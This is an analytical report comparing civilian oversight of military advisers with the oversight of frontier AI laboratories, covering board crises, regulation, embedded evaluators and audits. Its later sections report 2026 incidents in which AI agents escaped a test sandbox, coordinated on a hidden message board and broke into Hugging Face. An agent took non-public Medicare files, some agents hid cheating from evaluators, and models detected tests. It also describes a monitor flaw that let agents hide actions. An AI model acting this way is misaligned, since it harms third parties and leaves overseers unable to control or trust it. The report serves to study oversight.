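None of these studies assesses whether the advice was good. That would require forecasts precise enough to check. General Greene's estimate that Vietnam would take five years and 500,000 troops is precise enough, but Taylor's warning that a programme "may not be sufficient" fits almost any outcome. Even precise advice often can't be assessed, because a president tries one option and nobody learns how the others would have turned out.

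### Do leaders who let agencies argue make fewer mistakes?

In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost studies how advice reaches leaders. He calculates that since the Second World War, states have failed to achieve their goals in more than half of the international crises they started. He argues that many of the leaders who failed had misjudged their chances because of how they had organized their advisers.

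Jost classified the arrangements for advising leaders in 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. In the systems he calls integrated, diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers all have regular access to the leader and can see and challenge one another's information. In siloed systems, each agency reports to the leader but can't check what the others say. In fragmented systems, the leader largely decides without them, so officials have little reason to gather information. States with integrated systems were significantly less likely than the others to start crises in which they failed to get what they wanted.

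India illustrates the argument. In 1961 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru put military outposts in territory that China also claimed, partly because he thought China was unlikely to retaliate. His defence advisers feared that India could not hold the outposts, but they had little access to him under his advisory system, and China defeated India in 1962. India later created a National Security Council and, in Jost's account, judged its 2001–2002 crisis with Pakistan better. Comparing India at two points in time is more convincing than comparing it with another country. But by 2001 India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons, which gave both a strong reason for caution under any advisory system.

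A harder problem is that leaders choose these systems. Jost finds that leaders tend to shut officials out when they fear them politically, and are more likely to ignore officials altogether when their own main concerns are domestic. A suspicious, preoccupied leader might misjudge a foreign crisis under any system. Jost can reply that the systems don't simply reflect personality, because nearly two in five leaders switched types, most of them years after taking office. That weakens the objection, but a leader whose political situation has changed enough to prompt a reorganisation may also have changed in other ways.

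In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a largely admiring review of Jost's book, Mastro (2025) doubts that officials' information is as clear as the book's cases imply. Agencies often have incomplete evidence and interpret it differently, and leaders can bend accurate intelligence to fit what they already believe. She adds that leaders have little time in a crisis and that it remains unclear how much information is enough.

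A leader can also fail to achieve a goal without having miscalculated. Jost treats Lyndon Johnson's Vietnam decisions as an American example of what happens when a president closes off his advisers. If Gelb and Betts are right that Johnson already knew the odds were poor, better information would not necessarily have prevented the failure. Jost's evidence supports letting agencies argue in front of the leader, but it can't show how often the argument will change the decision.

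### The political price of overruling officers

Jost thinks some leaders accept worse advice because officials who know more can also do more damage if they disagree in public. Survey experiments suggest how much damage American officers can do. James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Feaver surveyed 5,500 American adults in the summer of 2012 for *Listening to the Generals* (CNAS, 2013). Military opposition cut support for using force abroad by 7 percentage points, while military endorsement raised it by only 3. The effect was largest among Republicans.

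Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, report a series of survey experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews. Some people learned senior officers' views before answering a question and others did not, so the difference between their answers shows the effect of those views. They conclude that officers can "nudge" public attitudes under certain conditions. A seven-point drop in support could turn an even split into a 43 per cent minority, which would worry a president. The effect could be smaller outside a survey, where the president can respond and other officers may disagree. It could also be larger if the opposition party repeats the generals' criticism for months.

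Many Americans also think that presidents should not overrule officers at all. Payne cites one survey in which 83 per cent of civilians said the president should basically follow the generals' advice in wartime, up from 67 per cent in 1998. Krebs, Ralston and Rapport (2021) surveyed 1,921 people in June 2019 for *No Right to Be Wrong*. Just over 45 per cent thought the president should use forces on the battlefield as senior officers advised even if he disagreed with them. The two surveys used different wording, so the lower figure doesn't mean that deference fell. Some people who favour following the generals' advice probably hesitate when they have to imagine an elected president giving way.

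Party loyalty affects the answers too. Krebs and colleagues found that Republicans, whom one might expect to be more deferential to the military, were less deferential while Donald Trump was president, and that Democrats wanted the military to act as a check on him. People therefore support deference partly because they want to restrain the other party's president. *More Deferential but Also More Political* (Krebs and Ralston, 2021) describes a change in American views of the military over twenty years that largely matches its title. The risk for a president is probably greatest when the generals agree with the opposition.

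Payne examines how George W. Bush and Barack Obama handled this risk during the Iraq war, when an average of 76 per cent of Americans expressed high confidence in the military and only 40 per cent in the presidency. General Cartwright, who gave Obama his extra option on Afghanistan, told Payne that "politically it's very difficult to criticize" the military. Officers can make a decision harder for a president by criticising it publicly or leaking. They can also let members of Congress and retired generals argue on their behalf, or carry out the order slowly.

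Payne identifies four ways in which presidents avoid a visible split:

- Deferring means letting the officers have their way.
- Horse-trading means offering them something else they want.
- Side-stepping means taking advice from people who agree with the president.
- Stacking the deck means arranging for the military to recommend what the president already prefers.

Bush used all four methods before and during the surge, Payne's main case. Because the methods come from a single war, the study shows that presidents use them, but not how often they do so or how well the methods work. Some of the methods also make the advice worse. A president who arranges to receive a welcome recommendation gains political cover but loses the chance to learn that he is wrong.

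### Leaving Afghanistan in 2021

Joe Biden accepted a public split with his generals over Afghanistan. In February 2020 Trump's administration had agreed with the Taliban that American troops would leave by May 2021, and about 2,500 remained when Biden took office. On 14 April 2021 he announced that they would all leave by 11 September. That September General Kenneth McKenzie, the regional commander, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had favored keeping 2,500 troops there. He had expected a full withdrawal to lead to the collapse of the Afghan army and eventually the government. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said he had also favored keeping troops there.

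Biden's reasons for leaving Afghanistan were mainly political. He thought that the Taliban would resume attacking Americans if U.S. forces stayed past the agreed date, and that he might then have to send more troops to a war he no longer considered worth fighting. The generals' forecast could not settle whether preventing a collapse was worth more years of war. When a senator asked Milley why he had not resigned, he answered that an officer should not resign just because a president rejects his advice. Feaver and Kohn hold the same view.

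Biden largely took military advice on how to withdraw the troops. He said in July that his commanders had told him to move quickly because "speed is safety". American forces left Bagram, their main air base, early that month. Milley later testified that they did not have enough troops to hold both Bagram and the embassy in Kabul under the limits they had been given. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, while thousands of Americans and Afghan allies were still waiting to leave. The airlift that followed evacuated more than 120,000 people, but a suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans.

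Milley and McKenzie told a House committee in 2024 that the State Department had ordered the evacuation too late. They had their own part in the withdrawal to defend, but the department's 2023 review also found that senior officials under both Trump and Biden had given too little thought to the worst case. A president without military training could have asked what would happen if Kabul fell before the evacuation started, who would give the order and which airfield they would use. Those questions were still necessary after Biden decided to leave and, if anything, McKenzie's warning made them more urgent.

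Americans seem to have judged the decision to leave Afghanistan separately from how it was carried out. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted in late August, mostly before the airport bombing, 54 per cent thought leaving was the right decision, but only 26 per cent thought the administration had handled it well. Biden's approval ratings fell that month and did not recover. His overruling the generals probably doesn't explain the fall, since most people still agreed with the decision the generals had opposed. The experiments don't help much here, because they tested support for starting military action rather than ending a war.

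The generals' advice is also hard to evaluate. McKenzie was right that a full withdrawal would bring down the Afghan government, though Milley said nobody had foreseen a collapse in 11 days. But nobody can check the separate forecast behind their recommendation, that 2,500 troops could have prevented the collapse at an acceptable cost.

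## Do overseers of AI laboratories face the same gap?

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also put people in authority over specialists who know more than they do. Few authors seem to have applied civil–military theory to them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes close by using principal–agent theory, which covers cases where one party acts for another and knows things the other can't see. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) had already used that theory to explain civilian control of the military. The comparison therefore has a respectable basis, though nobody seems to have tested it on laboratories.

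### Who knows what

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a chain of dependence in which society relies on governments, governments rely on laboratories, and boards rely on executives. At each link, the people who decide may know more than those who rely on them and may have stronger reasons to go ahead than to stop.

| Group | What they usually know | What they can easily miss | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
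| Technical staff | How they trained a model and how it did in tests | Why it behaves as it does; what other teams have seen | Run or stop particular jobs |
| Executives | Plans, deadlines and the problems staff pass upwards | Warnings that stay inside a team | Start, pause or release a model |
| Board or trust | What executives and committees report | Whatever the executives leave out | Replace the chief executive or the directors |
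| Regulators | Released products, required summaries, reported incidents | Which models a company uses internally, and for what | Enforce the law |

The third row covers several arrangements. For example, a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust whose members hold no shares in Anthropic helps choose Anthropic's directors.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, list seven things that one side in a lawsuit over AI tends to have and the other tends to lack: access to models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The list also applies to other overseers, such as regulators, who may lack all seven. A director can demand the documents and logs, at least in principle, but would need the company's staff to interpret them and its machines to repeat a test.

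Documents alone can mislead. Cen and colleagues describe an audit of a DNA-matching program's source code, which showed that the program ignored some of the genetic evidence and, as a result, overstated the likelihood of guilt. Nothing in the published method had indicated this. Robert McNamara had a similar problem in 1961, when the annexes to the Joint Chiefs' paper on Cuba were bleaker than its summary. But McNamara had the annexes, while outsiders often have to justify a request for information they have not seen. In disputes over the source code of another DNA program, courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of 24 cases.

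### Models that stay inside the company

When a company sells a model, customers, researchers, journalists and competitors all learn things about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company produces no such evidence, although it may have fewer safeguards and more access to the company's code and computers. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives.

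California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to send officials a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. Kwon and Casper find that officials receive no underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summary. Both laws also require a risk review before a company uses a model "extensively" for internal purposes, without defining that word. New York at least requires developers to register. In the European Union, regulators get detailed reports on models that reach the market, but for internal models they mainly get a high-level description of the company's procedures. A proposed federal law would let American officials demand code and data, but they would first need to know which company to ask.

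Internal models also keep changing. A company could assess a model in January and then retrain it every day in February, with each change too small to count as important under the company's own rules. The official summary would then describe a model that no longer existed, much as the Joint Chiefs' assessment still described a landing at Trinidad after that plan had been dropped.

A regulator who gets only a short summary from an AI laboratory four times a year, and can't send anyone to read the rest, is worse off than most presidents, who can send someone to the Pentagon to read a full war plan.

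### The dismissal that OpenAI's board reversed

Directors are much closer to the work than regulators, but OpenAI's board still complained in 2023 that it could not find out what was going on. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors.

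Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, gave her reasons on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*, in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), he told the board that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, but Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reports that the directors learned Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

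Altman has said he disagrees with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That fairly explains why staff thought the launch unimportant, but it also means that executives decided what was important enough to tell the directors.

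The board's authority turned out to be weak. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and Toner and two of her allies left the board.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair. According to OpenAI's summary of its findings, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary attributes the decision to a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety. It adds that the board acted without a full inquiry, did not let Altman answer its concerns, and did not expect to destabilise the company. Eliot Cohen's unequal dialogue would have required the directors to put their evidence to Altman. Toner says that Altman would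 have undermined the board if he had known what was coming. If she is right, the directors had formal authority over someone they did not dare to question. They also had no staff of their own, and according to Sutskever's later testimony, much of the evidence against Altman came from another executive.

### Who knew about the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models worked as agents, which use computer tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

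| 2026 | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Traced an alert to a test and found the agents' message board; advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Leaders of the incident response | Dealt with a break-in to an internal service; the message board was not apparent to them |
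| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed its cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Compared evidence with Hugging Face and found that its own agents had probably done it |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents. For five days, Hugging Face had told the public more about the attack than OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

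The on-call responders had information in June that their leaders still lacked in July, although the leaders had every right to see it. General Gray's estimate of the odds at the Bay of Pigs failed to reach McNamara in much the same way. Junior staff also treated a judgement about acceptable risk as a technical matter when they advised letting the test continue. In fairness to the staff, the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face, and on-call responders have little time to consider what a strange message board might lead to.

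OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company is still reviewing how it handled the earlier signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that the company took about two months to understand what the first signs meant, even with full access to its own records.

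Outsiders must rely on OpenAI's own account for much of this. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The review therefore excluded the weeks when staff saw the warnings, and OpenAI judged its own conduct in those weeks, as Admiral Burke and Allen Dulles judged theirs after the Bay of Pigs. The company did publish facts that embarrassed it, which makes its account more believable.

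Anthropic also found such problems late. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it searched about 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

### Who knew about the Medicare files

A few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and on 18 June (19 June in Australia) it retrieved files from the portal that were not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

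OpenAI discovered this only when it searched back through billions of test and training runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the date. Government documents released in November show that the security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email.

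Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models on 16 September, apparently without mentioning Australia. The company's rules put cases that affect other organisations on a slower track for security reasons. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts".

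The 84 days cover two failures. For about eight weeks, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known what its agent had done, so a duty to report could not have helped. For the next four weeks, people at OpenAI knew but the Australian government did not, and a strict reporting deadline might have shortened that period. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day.

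New York's law will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California's allows 15 days. But those reports go to state officials, and an incident has to be serious enough to count. It is unclear whether either law would have got the news to Canberra sooner.

### How laboratory staff differ from officers

In these episodes, the gap had the same parts as in war. Directors lacked private information, leaders missed warnings that their subordinates had seen, and specialists made decisions about risk that were someone else's to make. The comparison is weaker in other respects.

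Officers can usually explain how their own forces work, but AI developers have to test a model after training it to find out what it will do. Even an honest engineer may therefore have no good answer when a director asks whether a new model will stay within its limits. Officers are in that position when they predict what an enemy will do, as MacArthur was with China. Testing is also becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

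Laboratory staff can also leave together for a competitor, which military officers can't. A president who overrules the generals may lose some public support, but in November 2023 OpenAI's directors faced losing nearly everyone who knew how to do the work. The employees who signed the letter threatening to leave may have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, but they also had money at stake. Many laboratory staff own shares in their company, and OpenAI's employees were waiting for a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

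Resignations can also help overseers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and said publicly that the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Feaver and Kohn object to officers resigning in protest because it puts pressure on elected leaders. That objection carries less weight in a company, where voters don't choose the directors. For the same reason, directors can't simply claim the civilian leader's right to be wrong. They have a legal right to decide, but the people who would suffer from a bad decision can't vote them out.

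Regulators have a democratic mandate but are outside a laboratory's chain of command. A president can order a general to explain or change a plan, or relieve the general of command, while a regulator can do only what a statute allows, and a company can contest the regulator's actions in court.

Overseers' knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. An official who learned how armies work in 1985 could still follow much of a war plan in 1995. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Five months later, OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on another company for days. The programming tasks and the attack aren't directly comparable, but a director who relied on the February assessment would have been poorly prepared for the attack.

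Finally, the specialists are handing some of their own work to AI. Kwon and Casper quote the chief executive of Anthropic as saying in 2025 that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the figure for May 2026 as more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its products and systems. An outsider can't tell whether the share fell or the company was counting something else. Either way, staff who let AI write most of the code may know less about it than staff who wrote it themselves. The gap between the board and the engineers could then shrink without the board knowing any more than before.

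### Can disclosure close the gap?

Most proposals for overseeing AI laboratories call for more disclosure. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure fails as a remedy when systems become more capable. The paper compares six cases of AI governance, ranging from software that helps judges sentence offenders to the voluntary promises of frontier laboratories. The sentencing software is secret only because its owner protects it, and it predicts reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers do. If a court ordered the owner to reveal the method, a statistician could assess it. The most capable models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and Rost thinks full access to their internal workings and training records would not solve this problem.

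His evidence is thin, as he says himself. He devised the framework, chose the cases and gave all the ratings. The laboratories' promises may be weak because they are voluntary, rather than because the models are hard to understand, and six cases can't show which explanation is right.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that people can recognize some problems without a theory of how models think. In May, a team saw that agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to, but OpenAI lacked a way to get that observation to someone who would stop the test. Disclosure to a senior person or an outsider might have provided one. Some agents also tried to hide their cheating from the evaluator, but OpenAI says they were highly explicit about it in the reasoning they wrote as they worked. That reasoning helps only while somebody reads it and the models keep writing it openly.

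Cen and colleagues argue instead that one kind of access can often substitute for another. With enough computing power, an outsider who can't inspect a model's internal workings may learn nearly as much by asking it many questions and studying the logs. This protects trade secrets and makes it harder for a laboratory to justify refusing access. It works less well if the model can detect that it is being tested.

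Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish checking a model, which can be finished if someone defines the review in advance, from understanding it, which may never be complete. They want laboratories to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They concede that a review finished on time can still be wrong. Publishing these times would at least show whether checking was falling behind development, though a company under pressure could define the review so narrowly that it always kept up.

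In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) accepts that regulators can't gather the knowledge they would need and concludes that they should mostly not try. He would rely on general laws about harm, fraud and crime, which courts can apply to any technology. The Medicare case partly supports him, because Australia already had a law against computer intrusion and its government began to examine whether anyone had broken it. But the government learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, and Cen and colleagues show how hard it is to get evidence from a company that doesn't want to give it. Under Dickinson's approach, judges would face the same gap, usually after the damage had been done.

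Disclosure can therefore give overseers much of the information that only developers have, but it helps little with questions the developers can't answer either. Overseers still have to decide what to do about those questions, and they can do so without understanding the model better than its makers. In 1968, for example, when the generals could not tell Clark Clifford how they would win in Vietnam, he counted that against their request for more troops.

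## Which oversight practices carry over to AI laboratories?

Directors and regulators who can't judge a model for themselves can still question the people who built it, get a second opinion, employ their own experts and insist on hearing alternatives, as civilian leaders have done with their armed forces. They can also borrow the independent audit from finance. By late 2026 there was a version of each of these practices for AI, though several of these versions were only weeks old.

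### Questions from boards and governments

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closest to the role of a civilian leader who can question specialists and overrule them. It is part of the board of the non-profit that controls the company, and it can hold back a model. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* names four members in 2024. The chairman, Zico Kolter, ran a university department of machine learning, so at least one member could probably judge the quality of a technical answer. The other three were a technology executive, a retired Army general and a former corporate lawyer.

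Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying that requests for more data had delayed other models. The committee's requests have therefore had some effect, but the public doesn't know which models it delayed or what worried it.

The committee has the same weakness as a secretary of defense without a staff. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. All the non-profit's directors except Kolter also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. It is unclear whether the committee heard about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face. That warning never reached the leaders of OpenAI's incident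 response, so part-time directors probably had little chance to ask about it.

Governments can require companies to answer questions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that ignores a formal request for information or gives a misleading reply. Euractiv reported that month that the EU had asked AI developers to detail their security practices. This power is useful only if officials know what to ask about, which is difficult when a company doesn't release a model. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but usually long after the decisions they describe.

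### What outside evaluators have found

The AI counterpart of a second team of analysts is an outside body that tests models or safeguards. METR, a non-profit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and received a version without the usual safeguards and the model's raw written reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published, and readers can't tell whether that approval changed anything.

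A deeper review that summer produced the best evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes. The company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from that summary, and the evaluators were not free to say if it did.

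A review like this can fail for lack of time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and far more records than it could read. The team gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, described as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators had an expertise gap of their own because they relied on agents whose work they could only partly check.

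Poor methods are another weakness. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticised research on whether models scheme against their developers. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the institute as saying that many such tests "lack hypotheses and control conditions". The institute compared them with 1970s studies that read too much into anecdotes about chimpanzees using sign language. A badly designed test can exaggerate a danger as easily as miss one, so evaluators need sound methods as well as access to a model.

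### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a laboratory with continuing access to its systems and staff. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced in October that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports the terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Of these, Apollo Research has published the fullest terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project, and the blogger thezvi quotes the rules on publication in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

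| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; Apollo can ask for others |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; anything learned from conversations needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
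| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |

The restriction on conversations could keep evaluators from the employees who know about a problem. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with other employees who approach it, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. In June 2026, the people who knew about the agents' message board were on-call responders, whom an evaluator limited to approved researchers might never have met.

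The other three assessors have narrower tasks. METR will study one large training run, and Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi welcomes all four projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That is a reasonable defence of the projects as a pilot, but they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

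Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR can publish a warning but can't stop a training run. Still, METR's terms at Anthropic meet most of the conditions for a useful second team, because METR sees the same evidence as the company's staff and can publish its disagreement. The terms fall short on selection, because Anthropic chose its own evaluator.

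### Protection for staff who speak up

OpenAI's board once learned of an unapproved test from an employee in a hallway. A laboratory can rely less on luck for such warnings by protecting the people who give them. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for this protection in a 2024 open letter. Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees* lists their demands, including an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators or an independent expert body.

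Part of this request is already law. Kwon and Casper find that California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report risks, while New York's RAISE Act does not. Neither protection nor encouragement will help much if staff think they could lose their jobs for talking to outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account.

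Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. A company may properly punish a leak, but other employees will still judge from the punishment how risky it is to talk to an evaluator. A written list of what staff may share, agreed with the evaluators beforehand, would make employees less afraid to talk while keeping some information confidential.

### Hiring people who understand the answers

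Regulators need staff who can judge technical answers, but laboratories want to hire the same people. The UK AI Security Institute has tried hardest to compete. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what a leading laboratory can pay. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic.

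Former laboratory staff bring much the same benefits and dangers to oversight as retired generals do to civilian posts. They can recognise an evasive answer, but they may hope to work with their old colleagues again. The problem extends to non-profits such as METR, whose founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI.

A waiting period as long as the one for retired generals would not work for AI researchers, because most of what they knew would be out of date by the end of it. Shorter waiting periods are more practical. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. A regulator could also pair each former laboratory employee with someone who has never worked for a laboratory.

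### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as one reason for its November assessments. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate.

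State lawmakers have taken up audits too, in Illinois through SB 315 and in California through a registry of AI auditors. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but if laboratories can choose anyone on the list, they can pick the auditor who is easiest to satisfy.

Anthropic recognised this danger in June 2026, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for federal rules under which at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder, the evaluator would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would prevent "evaluator shopping". Yet the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that it will pay for the work and with which it already had a joint business group. Accenture would seem not to meet the standard Anthropic proposed in June.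 Anthropic acknowledges that rules on funding are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

There is good evidence from another industry that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

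The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether payment, assignment or repeat checks mattered most. Repeat checks would be harder for AI, because evaluators don't have an agreed way to measure whether a model is safe. But assignment and central payment would be easy to copy. Laboratories could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the evaluator.

### Can a board really choose to delay?

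A board has little choice if executives present an immediate release as the only alternative to losing the race. Events in 2026 show that there are other options. In June the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In September OpenAI released its next flagship model, Astra, but limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

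Later that month OpenAI held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. Jain also said that a model that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful but may be more likely to exceed its instructions. A board should see this kind of trade-off, because engineers can measure how often each version oversteps and how often it gives up, but deciding how much overstepping to accept in return for persistence is a judgement about risk.

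Financial commitments can make delay unrealistic even when it is listed as an option. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion. A company with commitments on that scale needs revenue to meet them, so a director who first hears about a safety problem after the company has signed may find that delay costs too much. Before approving such contracts, boards should therefore ask what a delay would cost.

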